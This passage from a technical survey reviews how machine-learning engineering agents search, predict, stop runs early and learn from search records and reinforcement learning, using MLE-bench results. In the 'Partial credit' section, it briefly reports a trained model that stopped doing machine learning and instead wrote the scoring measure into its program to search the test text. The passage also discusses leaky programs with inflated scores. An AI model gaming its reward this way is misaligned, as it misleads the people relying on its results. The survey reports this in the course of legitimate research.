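On MLE-bench Lite, Chen and colleagues found that this search did better than both greedy search and the same search without the penalty (*w* = 0). The strength of the penalty matters most for very fast programs. Under a four-hour limit, the default *w* = −0.07 multiplies a one-minute program's score by 1.47, so it needs a rescaled score of 0.68 to match a four-hour program with a score of 1. At *w* = −0.15, the multiplier is 2.28 and a score of 0.44 is enough, which explains why the stronger penalty filled the search with trivial programs.

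### Predicting the winner without running it

An experienced engineer can often tell which of two programs will perform better by reading them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested whether language models can do this too. They took 895 programs that AIDE and a related agent, AutoMind, had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks, and formed 18,438 pairs, leaving out ambiguous pairs. For each pair, they gave a language model both programs, a description of the task and a report on the data, and had it predict the better program and state its confidence.

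| Method | Correct winner |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.0% |
| Choosing the more complex program | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 61.5% |
| Validation scores from real runs | 72.2% |

The best model was therefore about halfway in accuracy between a coin toss and a real run, and it took seconds instead of hours. Its predictions depended on the data report, which might include the fact that only 8.5% of the labels are positive. In a comparison of different inputs, accuracy was 56.7% with the task description and code alone, 61.3% with the report added, and 56.8% with a report on the wrong data.

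Accuracy was highest on language tasks (66.9%) and lower on images (59.3%) and on a mixed group of tabular, audio and time-series tasks (57.4%). The model was slightly more accurate when the programs used different algorithms (62.8%) than when they used the same one (60.7%). This is a drawback for AIDE because its revisions usually keep their parent's algorithm. The model picked the best of five programs 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

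Zheng and colleagues then built the predictor into AIDE. Their agent, ForeAgent, writes ten possible improvements at each step, compares them in pairs, relies only on predictions with a confidence of at least 0.7, and runs the top candidate. They compared it with AIDE on five scientific tasks, including the cactus competition, with three 12-hour runs each. ForeAgent explored 3.2 times as many programs as AIDE, reached its peak in about a sixth of the time, and beat 6% more of the human entrants on average. Five tasks are too few to show how large the benefit would be on other tasks.

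In the bell-curve model, an accuracy of 61.5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Using such a filter to pick one program out of ten gains roughly as much as running three programs and keeping the one with the highest validation score. This probably overstates the gain, because ten revisions of one parent are harder to tell apart than programs from different runs.

Zheng and colleagues treat the 72.2% from real runs as the upper limit for prediction. This is doubtful because a model that reads the code doesn't depend on the validation score and can detect problems that don't show up in it, such as the labels that produced a log loss of 0.0. Combining the model's prediction with the validation score might work better than using either alone.

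### Stopping a run that is going badly

An agent can still save time by checking on a run after it has started. Zhou and colleagues say that post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, has no quick proxy like the loss in Si and colleagues' task. Its stages minimise different losses on different scales, and models with similar losses can differ in ability. In Zhou and colleagues' Athanor project, a full evaluation took about 26 minutes, and a typical reinforcement learning job, which trains the model to produce answers that score well, took 1.6 hours.

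One of the four agents found a signal that took less compute to get. It had seen that its model often repeated itself endlessly when made to always choose the most likely next token, as the evaluation required for most tasks. Of the 292 logic answers that reached the length limit, 238 had fallen into such loops. The agent started a reinforcement learning job and checked a small validation set after 25 steps. The maths score had dropped from 0.36 to 0.23, and the other scores had barely moved.

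The agent stopped the job after working out that the training answers came from random sampling, which rarely causes loops, so the training had almost no loops to penalise. It changed the program to generate a quarter of the training answers the same way as the evaluation. After 20 steps of the new run, loops on the validation set had fallen from 86 to 18 and the maths score had risen from 0.33 to 0.53. A full evaluation at step 40 gave 57.3, up from 49.7 before reinforcement learning.

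The small test closely matched the real evaluation here because it generated answers the same way. The agent also had an explanation for the failure, which is a better reason to stop than a low score alone. But nobody finished the first run, so it might have recovered.

### What each method saves and what it may discard

| Method | What it saves | Good candidates it may discard |
|---|---|---|
| Successive halving | 69% to 81% of GPU time in the example | Programs that learn slowly at first |
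| Hyperband | 46% in the example | Slow learners that start in a group with short first tests |
| Fixed 25-minute run | All training beyond the limit | Ideas that help only in longer runs or larger models |
| MARS's time penalty | Later runs on slow branches | Slow designs that a few more revisions would have made the best |
| Prediction | The entire run of each rejected program | Programs whose advantage is hard to see in the code |
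| Stopping early | The rest of a failing run | Runs that get worse before they get better |

An agent can combine these methods, for example by predicting which ideas are worth a short run and then choosing which short runs to extend, but the mistakes add up. If the best candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 51% chance of passing all three. The agent won't detect the loss, because rejected programs never get a full run. It could measure how reliable its tests are by occasionally giving a rejected program a full run, though this would use up some of the time the tests were meant to save.

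## Turning search records into training data

Faster experiments and tests that use less compute do not change the language model that proposes code. After a day on the cactus task, an agent starts its next image task with the same model and may have to rediscover that a network pretrained on other photographs beats a small one trained from scratch. The solution tree contains that lesson, but the model can learn it only from training examples, so someone has to choose which parts of the tree to train it on.

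### What a finished tree offers

In the invented cactus trace, AIDE wrote ten programs and submitted program 9. That small tree already contains five kinds of training example.

| Part of the tree | Example from the cactus trace | What a model would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Best program | Given the task, write program 9 | To write a strong first draft |
| Path to the best program | Given program 8, write program 9 | To improve a working program |
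| Better and worse siblings | Given the task, prefer program 1 (95.0%) to program 3 (91.2%) | To tell promising ideas from weak ones |
| Repairs | Given program 7 and its error message, write program 8 | To fix broken code |
| Choice of program to extend | After program 6 scores below its parent, return to program 5 | To direct the search |

The easiest training example to extract from a search record is the task description paired with the best program. But AIDE found that program through experiments, and a model that sees only the task description doesn't have their results. The model can at most learn what usually works on tasks of this kind, and it needs examples from many tasks to do so, because with only one it would memorise the solution.

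The path to program 9 runs through programs 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and two of these crashed. A filter that kept only revisions with a higher score would discard program 7, which enlarged the photographs, even though its repaired version raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2%. Researchers at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University addressed this problem in *Frontis-MA1* (2026). They trained a model to draft, improve, debug and combine programs. When a series of repairs ended in a working program, they traced the series back to the revision that started it, and a language model picked out the useful steps. Their training set has 17,245 complete drafts and 9,014 steps from search trees.

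Repairs have the most reliable labels because a program either runs or crashes, but a program that runs can still be wrong. The program with the false log loss of 0.0 ran without errors, and a model trained on it could repeat the bug in later searches.

The choice of which program to extend is the hardest to learn from a tree. AIDE makes this choice with a fixed rule, so a model that copied AIDE's choices would learn only that rule, which already exists as a few lines of code. Learning which choice would have led to the best result would be more useful, but the tree has no results for branches that AIDE never extended, so nobody knows how good program 1 could have become. The Huawei team behind ScienceFlow needed up to 336 hours of experiments to recheck seven such decisions, which gave one label per decision.

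### Why AlphaZero's records are richer

AlphaZero doesn't have this problem because its search compares many moves from every position. Each search gives the network a training target for every legal move, which is that move's share of the visits. If 800 simulations visit three moves 480, 240 and 80 times, the targets are 60%, 30% and 10%, and every other legal move gets 0%. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) traces this use of visit shares to the original form of expert iteration.

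In the cactus tree, program 5 has two children, one that switched the optimiser and one that enlarged the photographs. Each has a count of 1, as would almost any other revision AIDE had tried, because the model rarely writes the same program twice. These counts therefore don't show how promising a revision is, and neither does a count of 0. In chess, a legal move gets no visits when the network and the search together rate it as unpromising, but an untried revision may be one that the language model never produced as a candidate.

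Branches already in the tree have visit counts. After ten programs, the branches that began with programs 1, 2 and 3 contained one, six and one working programs, respectively. A model could learn to reproduce those shares, but this would teach it where to search next, not what code to write.

A common substitute is to weight the programs that the search did try. *Frontis-MA1* writes the training objective as

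$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(s)\,\log g_\theta(p\mid\tau,a,c)\,\big]$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the probability that the model writes program *p*, given the task τ, the operator *a* and the context *c*, such as the parent program and its results. The weight *w(s)* depends on the program's score *s*. The simplest case is supervised training, which gives a positive weight to programs that pass a quality filter and leaves out the rest. The model then learns to write the programs that passed, but it gets no information about the many revisions the search didn't try.

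### How MLExpert learns from a teacher

Du and colleagues trained MLExpert on records of complete runs by a teacher, a stronger language model that the student learns to imitate. The teacher for machine learning tasks was GLM-5.2. The student was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token.

The student first trained on general coding and tool use. Du and colleagues then prepared the machine learning records in these steps:

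1. **Collect runs.** GLM-5.2 worked on 288 tasks, 154 from their own converted Kaggle competitions and 134 from MLE-Dojo, a public collection. They removed any that overlapped with MLE-bench.
2. **Grade every submission.** Each one got a standing between 0 and 1 on the competition's private leaderboard, with 1 the best.
3. **Drop weak runs.** They discarded a run if its best submission stood below 0.4.
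4. **Cut off the decline.** If later submissions were clearly worse than the best one, they ended the record shortly after the best one.
5. **Mask the tool output.** The student trained only on text that the teacher wrote.

For step 4, they measured how far the average standing fell after the first best submission, as a share of that best standing:

$$d=\frac{b_{\text{best}}-\bar b_{\text{after}}}{b_{\text{best}}}$$

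They cut the record if *d* was above 0.05. For example, if a run's submissions score 0.50, 0.62, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.66, the last two average 0.68, so *d* is 0.15 and the record ends near the third submission. If the last two had scored 0.79 and 0.77, *d* would be 0.025 and the record would continue to the final submission. When cutting, they also kept up to ten further tool interactions, chosen at random, presumably so that the student doesn't learn to stop as soon as it submits something good.

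Each record keeps everything before the cut, including failed experiments. A record of the cactus search that ended at program 9 would therefore train the student to write program 6, the unsuccessful change of optimiser, as well as program 8. Keeping the failures is a drawback because the loss gives equal weight to every sentence the teacher wrote, but it also lets the student learn how the teacher responds when an experiment fails.

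Masking in step 5 follows from what a record contains. Between the teacher's decisions are error messages, training logs and scores. If the student also trained to predict these, it would learn to make up the result of an experiment instead of running it. Du and colleagues therefore leave this text in the context, where the student can read it, but exclude it from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t\in\mathcal{M}}\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

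The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains only the positions of tokens the teacher wrote, which make up its reasoning, messages and tool calls. So the student learns to request a training run and respond to a score of 97.9%, but not to generate the score itself.

Because the filter uses leaderboard standings, a bug in a program's own validation code cannot get a bad run accepted as a training example. The hidden answers belong to training tasks, so using them doesn't compromise the later test on MLE-bench. But the filter favours tasks the teacher model can already handle. The 412 machine learning runs that Du and colleagues kept cover only 236 of the 288 tasks.

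The training set also includes 224 runs on scientific tasks and some shorter records. The shorter records include successful first solutions and the work of a separate sub-agent that analyses data and diagnoses results. The sub-agent's work makes up 1,843 of the 4,961 machine learning records. The whole set contains about 302 million tokens, and the student model was trained on it for eight epochs.

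### Results from supervised training alone

General coding data raised the student's medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 37.9% to 47.0%, the machine learning records raised it to 62.1%, and a later stage of online reinforcement learning raised it to 72.7%. Each figure averages three runs per task, so the rise from 47.0% to 62.1% is ten extra medals in 66 attempts. Those two figures have standard errors of about 1.5 points each, so the gain is well beyond run-to-run variation, though both come from the same 22 tasks. The smaller gain from general coding data is less certain because the untrained model's results varied more, with a standard error of 5.5 points.

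Supervised training also helped on a different kind of task. Du and colleagues had each model design a procedure for using a small, fixed language model to solve competition maths problems. On problems from other years, the untrained student's procedure solved 23.3% and the supervised student's solved 38.1%. Each model produced only one procedure, so this is weak evidence of transfer.

Two other 35-billion-parameter agents from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory learned from similar records. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) introduced Agents-A1, whose teachers worked in software that records a tree of programs. The team regraded each run, kept those with valid and competitive submissions, and trimmed segments where the work got worse. It then trained the model on about 100,000 records from many fields at once, including web research and science. *Sage-A1.5* (2026)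 describes a successor, for which the team reused MLExpert's cutting rule.

| Model | Built on | Medal rate before | After supervised training | After all training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLExpert | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9% | 62.1% | 72.7% |
| Agents-A1 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.2% | 39.4% | 43.9% |
| Sage-A1.5 | Agents-A1 | 43.9% | no separate figure | 65.2% |

Agents-A1 gained about 15 points from supervised training, or ten more medals in 66 attempts, but the mixture of fields makes it impossible to tell how much of this came from the machine learning records. The mixture also lowered the model's score with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from 47.4 to 41.6. The team attributes such losses to a conflict between long reasoning and working in many short steps with tools.

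The Sage-A1.5 team gave supervised training a smaller role in machine learning, using it mainly to teach the model how to use the tools. Most of the expertise came later through on-policy distillation, in which the student does the work and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token that the student might write next. The student then shifts its own probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets guidance on its own mistakes, which a teacher's records may never contain. This guidance is available before an experiment finishes, so a slow training run doesn't hold up learning.

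The machine learning teacher for Sage-A1.5 has the same medal rates as MLExpert to two decimal places, with the same standard errors, so it is almost certainly the same model. If so, GLM-5.2 taught MLExpert, which then taught Sage-A1.5. Sage-A1.5 ended up 7.5 points below its teacher, though it was trained on many other fields at the same time.

### Teacher imitation and expert iteration

That chain of teachers has only part of an amplify-then-distill loop. The teacher improved its programs by trial and error and the filter kept the better runs, but in expert iteration the proposer would learn from its own searches and then search again with the same budget. Expert iteration works if the second search finds better programs than the first, preferably on tasks that were not in the training data.

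A student model that imitates a teacher can catch up with it, but then needs a better teacher to keep improving. In expert iteration, the model learns to match its own performance with search. As the model improves, its search may improve too, giving it better results to learn from.

MLExpert may have been near the first limit after supervised training. *Frontis-MA1* reports that GLM-5.2, MLExpert's teacher, had medal rates of 59.1% in Claude Code and 62.1% in the Frontis team's own search software. MLExpert's 62.1% is about the same. The comparison is rough because MLExpert had a much more powerful GPU and different software. Still, training on a second batch of GLM-5.2's records would probably have added much less than the first.

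The Frontis team also used stronger teacher models for its supervised examples, but a search rule chose the parent program. MLExpert's records include that choice because the model itself decides which branch to pursue. Both teams then trained their models on the models' own experiments through reinforcement learning, which updates the model as results come in instead of after a round of complete searches.

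Complete rounds of generating attempts and training on the successful ones exist in fields where checking an answer takes little compute. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) describes BFS-Prover-V2, a language model that proves theorems. In each round, the model and a tree search attempt about 3 million mathematical problems in roughly 10 million searches. The model then trains on the steps of the successful proofs, and the updated model starts the next round. *Search-E1* (2026) describes a model that answers questions by looking up information. It alternates between reinforcement learning and training on its own successful attempts, with no outside teacher, but every question has a fixed reference answer.

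The term "expert iteration" can also refer to a method that involves no training. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), an agent works in rounds that each start with a fresh conversation, and it uses files to pass on what it has learned. The authors call this non-parametric expert iteration because the model's parameters never change. The agent may do better in later rounds, but any improvement in the proposer depends on the files.

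No published system appears to have completed two rounds of expert iteration on real machine learning experiments. AceGRPO may come closest. According to *Frontis-MA1*, it reuses the records of repeated experiments for training. Du and colleagues group it with methods that train the model online.

### The cost of one round

The missing second round is easier to understand from the price of the first. Suppose a team runs four searches on each of 200 tasks, with 12 GPU-hours per search:

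$$200\times4\times12=9{,}600\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

One round of searching would cost about $31,000 at the $3.20 per GPU-hour implied by the Athanor project's budget. It would take four days on 100 GPUs or 50 days on eight. Running and training the language model cost extra. Checking for progress, with three 12-hour runs on each of the 22 Lite tasks, adds 792 GPU-hours per round. Five rounds of searching and checking would take about 52,000 GPU-hours.

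One round of BFS-Prover-V2 involves 10 million searches, which would take 120 million GPU-hours if each ran for 12 hours on one GPU. Expert iteration on machine learning code therefore has to learn from far fewer searches.

The number of examples depends on how fast the programs run. If an agent finishes a program every ten minutes, the 800 searches produce 57,600 programs. If each program takes four hours, the searches produce 2,400, and a filter removes many of those.

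Running every task the same number of times also wastes effort. On an easy task where 80% of runs pass the filter, a team that stops after the first success needs about 1.25 runs on average. On a hard task where 10% pass, four runs have a 34% chance of producing at least one example, while 20 runs have an 88% chance. When the Frontis team collected its supervised examples, it stopped work on a task once it had enough good programs or had used up that task's budget, which left more attempts for the hard tasks.

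### Wrong labels

Noisy scores make some of these training examples wrong. In the earlier example, two programs differed by half a point in true accuracy, and the better one scored higher 79% of the time on a shared set of 1,000 validation examples. If all of a tree's sibling pairs were like this one, 21% of the preference labels would favor the worse program, or about 26% with the variation between training runs included. Training on such a label makes the model more likely to write the worse program.

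Evaluating each program several times would reduce the errors. But most of the labelled data has already been used to train the model, so a fresh validation sample usually requires a new split and another full training run. If each run takes one GPU-hour, a budget of 9,600 GPU-hours allows 9,600 evaluations, enough for at most 4,800 separate pairs of programs with each program evaluated once. The table excludes variation between training runs and is based on the assumption that repeated evaluations have independent errors.

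| Evaluations per program | Pairs | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 | 3,792 (79%) | 1,008 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 2,088 (87%) | 312 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,128 (94%) | 72 |

Evaluating each program four times removes most of the label errors but also three-quarters of the pairs. If the errors are random, each wrong label roughly cancels a correct one, which leaves a surplus of 2,784 correct labels with one evaluation per program and 1,056 with four. On this simple count, it is better to test more programs once each. That no longer holds if the errors have a common cause, such as leaky programs repeatedly getting the higher score. More pairs would then only train the model more strongly to write leaky programs, and repeating the same faulty evaluation wouldn't help.

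The team can also get accurate labels with fewer evaluations by dropping pairs with similar scores. If it evaluates every program once and keeps only pairs whose scores differ by more than one point, about 1,070 of the 4,800 pairs remain, and 96% of their labels are correct. Evaluating every program four times and keeping all the pairs gives about the same accuracy. In a real tree, where some siblings differ much more than others, this filter would mostly keep pairs with a large difference. The model would learn to avoid decision trees on photographs, but not whether to train for a few more rounds.

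Repeated evaluation makes more sense for the best programs, because there are few of them and their scores are the most likely to be inflated by luck. At an hour per run, running the top three programs for each of the 200 tasks another three times would take 1,800 GPU-hours, or 19% of the GPU time the searches used.

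## Reinforcement learning from experiment results

Supervised training on search records teaches a proposer to copy programs that have already passed a filter, usually ones written by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning trains the proposer on its own attempts. The proposer writes a program, a computer runs it, and a fixed rule converts the result into a numerical reward. Training then makes programs with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely, so the proposer also learns from its failures.

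### From a score to an update

The standard method, the policy gradient, changes the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here *s* is what the model sees, such as the task and earlier results, *a* is the program it writes, and π is the probability that it writes that program. The gradient of log π points in the direction that makes the program more likely. The advantage $\hat A$ is the program's reward compared with what the model normally gets, so training makes a program more likely if it did better than usual and less likely if it did worse.

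A popular version called GRPO estimates the advantage by making several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four cactus programs earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

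Models that learn to fix ordinary software get their rewards from unit tests, which finish in seconds. Programs that train machine learning models take much longer to run. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 196 seconds per program on 60 MLE-bench tasks. In the paper's training runs, each update covers 16 tasks with four attempts at each, and an attempt lasts up to 20 turns. If every turn runs a program, one update needs up to 1,280 program runs.

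| Time per program | Machine-hours per update | Machine-hours for 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (unit tests) | 1.8 | 180 |
| 196 seconds | 70 | 7,000 |
| 1 hour | 1,280 | 128,000 |

Adding machines shortens the wait only up to a point. The 64 attempts can run in parallel, but the 20 programs within each attempt must run in order because each depends on earlier results. If each program took an hour, an update would take 20 hours no matter how many GPUs the team had.

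### Quick programs and slow ones

Updating the model as soon as enough results have arrived, without waiting for the slowest programs, saves time. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found that it also makes training drift towards quick programs. On the task of predicting which requests for free pizza succeeded, the average running time fell steeply during training. The model settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. A slower program from their later experiments took 115 seconds and scored 0.66.

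They explain the drift with a simple count. If the model writes a program with probability π and the program takes time Δ*t*, then in a training period of length *T* it finishes about

$$n\approx\frac{\pi\,T}{\Delta t}$$

times. Suppose two programs are equally likely, one takes a minute and the other an hour, and the machines spend ten hours on each. The slow program is much better, with an advantage of 1.0 against 0.2.

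| | 1-minute program | 60-minute program |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 600 | 10 |
| Advantage per run | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total pull on the model | 120 | 10 |
| Total pull with duration weighting | 120 | 600 |

Without a correction, training pulls the model towards the worse program 12 times as strongly as towards the better one. Yang and colleagues multiply each update by the program's running time, which cancels the Δ*t* in the count. The pull towards the slow program is then five times as strong, which matches the ratio of the advantages. They also divide by the average running time in the batch to keep the updates from becoming too large. In this example the average is about two minutes, so a quick run gets a weight of 0.5 and a slow run a weight of 30. One lucky slow run can therefore move the model as much as 60 quick ones, which makes training noisier.

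The correction is the right size if the software gives each program machine time in proportion to its probability, which is the assumption behind the count. If each machine instead draws a program, runs it to the end and then draws another, the two programs finish equally often in the long run, so there is no bias to correct and duration weighting would favour the slow program 60 to 1.

The algorithm that Yang and colleagues describe starts more programs than it needs and updates the model once a batch of 128 has finished. If it started 128 one-minute programs and 128 slower ones, then dropped the unfinished ones, the batch would contain only one-minute programs. Weighting could not help because there would be no slow runs to weight.

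In the experiments, duration weighting led the model to slower and better programs, such as ones using gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees), but the average running time still fell during training. Slow programs also time out more often, so some of this fall may be due to their lower rewards, which duration weighting doesn't change.

### Partial credit

Most of a weak model's programs fail, which is a problem even before speed matters. If a program that can't load the data gets the same reward as one that trains a good model but saves its predictions in the wrong folder, training doesn't favor the second, even though it is nearly right. On a task to pick out the phrase that conveys a tweet's sentiment, the model stopped using machine learning. Instead, it wrote the scoring measure into its program and searched the test text for the phrase with the best value.

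Yang and colleagues give partial credit for progress through a program:

1. An untrained copy of the model inserts print statements after steps such as loading the data and training the model.
2. The program runs, and ordinary code looks for those messages in its output.
3. A failed program gets −10, plus 0.1 for each message it reached.
4. A program with a valid submission gets its actual score, generally between −1 and 1.

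Their prompt lists seven messages, so a program that fails at the last step can receive a reward of −9.3. This is still far below the reward for any valid submission, but it matters when every program in a batch fails, because the nearly correct ones have the highest rewards.

They use an untrained copy so that the model being trained doesn't learn to print the messages without doing the work. The model being trained could presumably still put the messages in its own code, but it would gain at most 0.7 points, while a working program gains about nine. With partial credit, average scores rose faster on the three tasks they show. Without it, more training runs never produced a valid submission.

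### Twelve tasks, twelve models

Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They chose 12 MLE-bench tasks for which it could write at least one valid program in 128 attempts, and trained a separate copy for each task. Half of the prompts had the model improve an earlier program. Training took one to three days on eight GPUs. They compared the best of 128 final programs with AIDE's results with much larger models.

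| Task and measure | 3B model in AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AIDE | 3B model after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza requests (higher is better) | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.663 |
| Tweet phrases (higher is better) | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.596 |
| Matching patent phrases (higher is better) | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.527 |
| Identifying leaves (lower is better) | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.124 |
| Chatbot preferences (lower is better) | 11.48 | 2.211 | 1.081 |

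On average, the trained model did 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the paper's text, it had the best result on eight of the 12 tasks, but the paper's table shows seven. Some of these wins mean little. On the chatbot task, for example, a blind guess scores about 1.10. The winning program did barely better than that, and AIDE's program did worse than guessing.

The comparison also gives the trained model advantages unrelated to learning. Its reward was the score on the test data, which AIDE never saw during its search, and the best of the 128 programs was then chosen using the same test scores. The trained model used 192 to 576 GPU-hours per task, while AIDE with Claude used one GPU for 24 hours. The experiment shows that a small model can keep improving on one task when it gets the test score as feedback, but not that it learned anything useful for another task, which Yang and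 colleagues leave to future work.

### Tiny synthetic tasks

SandMLE, the system by Zhou and colleagues, attacks the running time directly. Most of the time in machine learning experiments goes on processing data, so they made tasks with very little of it, only 50 to 200 training samples each. Language models build a task in these steps:

1. Reduce a real competition to its structure, such as sorting images into 23 very unequal classes.
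2. Move it to a new setting and add a difficulty. In one case, photographs of wild animals became photographs of road damage with motion blur from a moving car.
3. Write a program that generates the data and labels each example by a hidden rule plus noise.
4. Train several simple and advanced methods on the data, and use their scores to set the medal thresholds.
5. Write the scoring code and the task description.

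The 60 competitions yielded 912 usable tasks, 848 for training and 64 for validation. The average running time fell from 196 seconds to 14, a factor of 13.7. By the earlier count, 100 updates would need about 500 machine-hours instead of 7,000. The model can therefore finish every attempt before each update, so the results always come from its current version.

The reward has several levels so that a weak model gets credit for modest progress:

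| Achievement | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Correct format for its reasoning | up to 0.1 |
| Valid submission | 0.3 |
| Above the median threshold | 0.1 |
| Bronze threshold | 0.2 |
| Silver threshold | 0.2 |
| Gold threshold | 0.1 |

A correctly formatted attempt that reaches bronze receives a reward of 0.7. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only correct formatting and gold medals, the medal rate of their largest model (30 billion parameters) on MLE-bench Lite fell from 27.3% to 13.6%. That drop is three of the 22 tasks, but the two smaller models also did worse.

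### What the tiny tasks taught

Reinforcement learning increased the number of Lite tasks, out of 22, on which each model won a medal. The model with 8 billion parameters went from three to five, the one with 14 billion from four to five, and the one with 30 billion from three to six. These numbers are small, but all three models improved. Supervised training on 60 runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet helped only the largest model, which went from three medals to five.

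A larger test used 62 other Kaggle tasks from MLE-Dojo, whose HumanRank score is the share of the leaderboard that a submission beats. The headline gain of 32.4% is for the largest model, run in one agent program, MLE-Agent. The last column below divides the HumanRank score by the share of valid submissions, assuming invalid ones count as zero.

| Model and agent | Valid submissions | HumanRank | HumanRank per valid submission |
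|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, MLE-Agent | 71.0% → 83.9% | 29.1 → 38.6 | 41 → 46 |
| 30B, AIDE | 59.7% → 77.4% | 26.0 → 28.7 | 44 → 37 |
| 14B, MLE-Agent | 27.4% → 40.3% | 9.6 → 12.6 | 35 → 31 |
| 14B, AIDE | 74.2% → 75.8% | 37.7 → 37.9 | 51 → 50 |

In three of the four cases, all of the gain comes from more valid submissions, and the average valid submission placed slightly lower than before. The extra submissions may come from harder tasks, so the lower average doesn't mean the models got worse at machine learning. The results suggest that training on the tiny tasks mainly taught the models to write a program that runs and saves its predictions correctly. That skill carried over to new agents better than what the supervised models learned by imitation. With MLE-Agent, the supervised version of the 30B model made valid submissions on only 17.7% of tasks, far fewer than the untrained model.

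This is roughly what one would expect from such small datasets. A model can practise reading error messages, choosing a suitable measure and revising a program after a bad result just as well on 150 images as on 150,000. But it can't learn at what point a large network overtakes a small one after hours of training, or how to fit a big dataset into memory, because neither situation comes up with so little data.

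A program's running time also affects whether the model learns from it. During training, Zhou and colleagues stop any program that runs longer than 90 seconds and leave the whole attempt out of the update. This avoids penalizing the model for trying something slow, but it also means that the model is never rewarded for a program that needs more than 90 seconds, even though programs may run for four hours in the final test.

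Small test sets also make the rewards noisy. The road-damage task has 147 images. If 30 of them form the test set, the measured accuracy of a program with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about eight points. The task's silver and gold thresholds are 13 points apart, so a program could easily reach one rather than the other by chance. Those thresholds use a measure that averages over classes, which is probably noisier still.

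### One reward per experiment

Du and colleagues trained MLExpert on real competition data, where complete attempts take much longer. A run can last 12 hours and contain many experiments. If the model gets one reward at the end, it doesn't learn which of its decisions helped, and the training hardware sits idle for hours before each batch.

Other groups deal with this by training the model on smaller pieces of a run. According to Du and colleagues, ML-Agent combines demonstrations of whole runs with reinforcement learning on single steps. Frontis-MA1 trains separate operators and leaves the choice between them to an external search. Neither approach trains the model on the long chain of choices between experiments.

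Du and colleagues cut a run at each experiment result. Everything the model does between one result and the next, including reading data, planning and rewriting code, forms a window, and all the text the model wrote in that window gets the same reward. The windowed method uses these rewards:

| Result of the experiment | Basic reward | After the progress bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Error caused by the model | −1.0 | no bonus |
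| No such error, but nothing to score | −0.6 | no bonus |
| Valid submission below bronze | −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.2 |
| Bronze or silver | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Gold | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

The progress bonus is 0.2 if the score is better than that of the previous valid submission, −0.2 if it is worse, and 0 if it is the same or there is no earlier submission. Medal thresholds put different measures on one scale, so the same rules can apply to both log loss and accuracy.

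The method uses this reward directly as the advantage, without comparing it with other attempts at the same task. The bonus is never large enough to change the reward's sign. A revision that improves a poor program but stays below bronze still gets −0.2, so the update makes that text less likely, though by a smaller amount than if the score had fallen. The reward is 1.8 when a revision lowers a gold-medal program's score without losing the medal. On a task too hard for the model, every window makes it less likely to repeat what it did, including the useful steps.

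### Learning before the run is over

Each finished window can enter a training batch while the run continues. The hardware that updates the model spent 39.3% of its time waiting for data with windows, compared with 87.6% with GRPO on whole runs, so it spent almost five times as much of its time training.

The saving creates a mismatch, because the model changes during the run. By hour ten, a window may contain text from an older version. The method corrects for this by comparing the probability of each token under the model just before the update with its probability under the version that wrote it:

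$$q=\frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{older}}(\text{token})}$$

If the older version of the model gave a token a probability of 10% and the current one gives it 20%, the current one would write it twice as often, so the token gets twice the weight. The reward part of the update only uses tokens whose ratio of current to older probability is between 0.2 and 4. A token whose probability has fallen from 10% to 1% has a ratio of 0.1, so it no longer affects that part.

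This correction accounts for old text but not for running time. In a 12-hour run, a task with ten-minute experiments can produce up to 72 windows, while a task with four-hour experiments produces three. The training loss averages over windows without weighting them by duration, so tasks with quick experiments influence the model more. Yang and colleagues' weighting would be one way to balance the tasks, but training would then rely heavily on a few long experiments.

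### Does the progress bonus ignore noise?

It doesn't. Any change in the score earns the full bonus or penalty, even in the fourth decimal place:

$$T=0.2\times\operatorname{sign}(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{previous}})$$

This formula is for measures where higher is better. If a revision makes no real difference, the two scores will still rarely be identical, so the sign of the bonus is close to random. For the earlier example of a half-point improvement scored on 1,000 shared examples, the better program scores higher 79% of the time. The average bonus is then 0.2 × (0.79 − 0.21), or about 0.12, which has the right sign, but about one window in five gets a bonus with the wrong sign.

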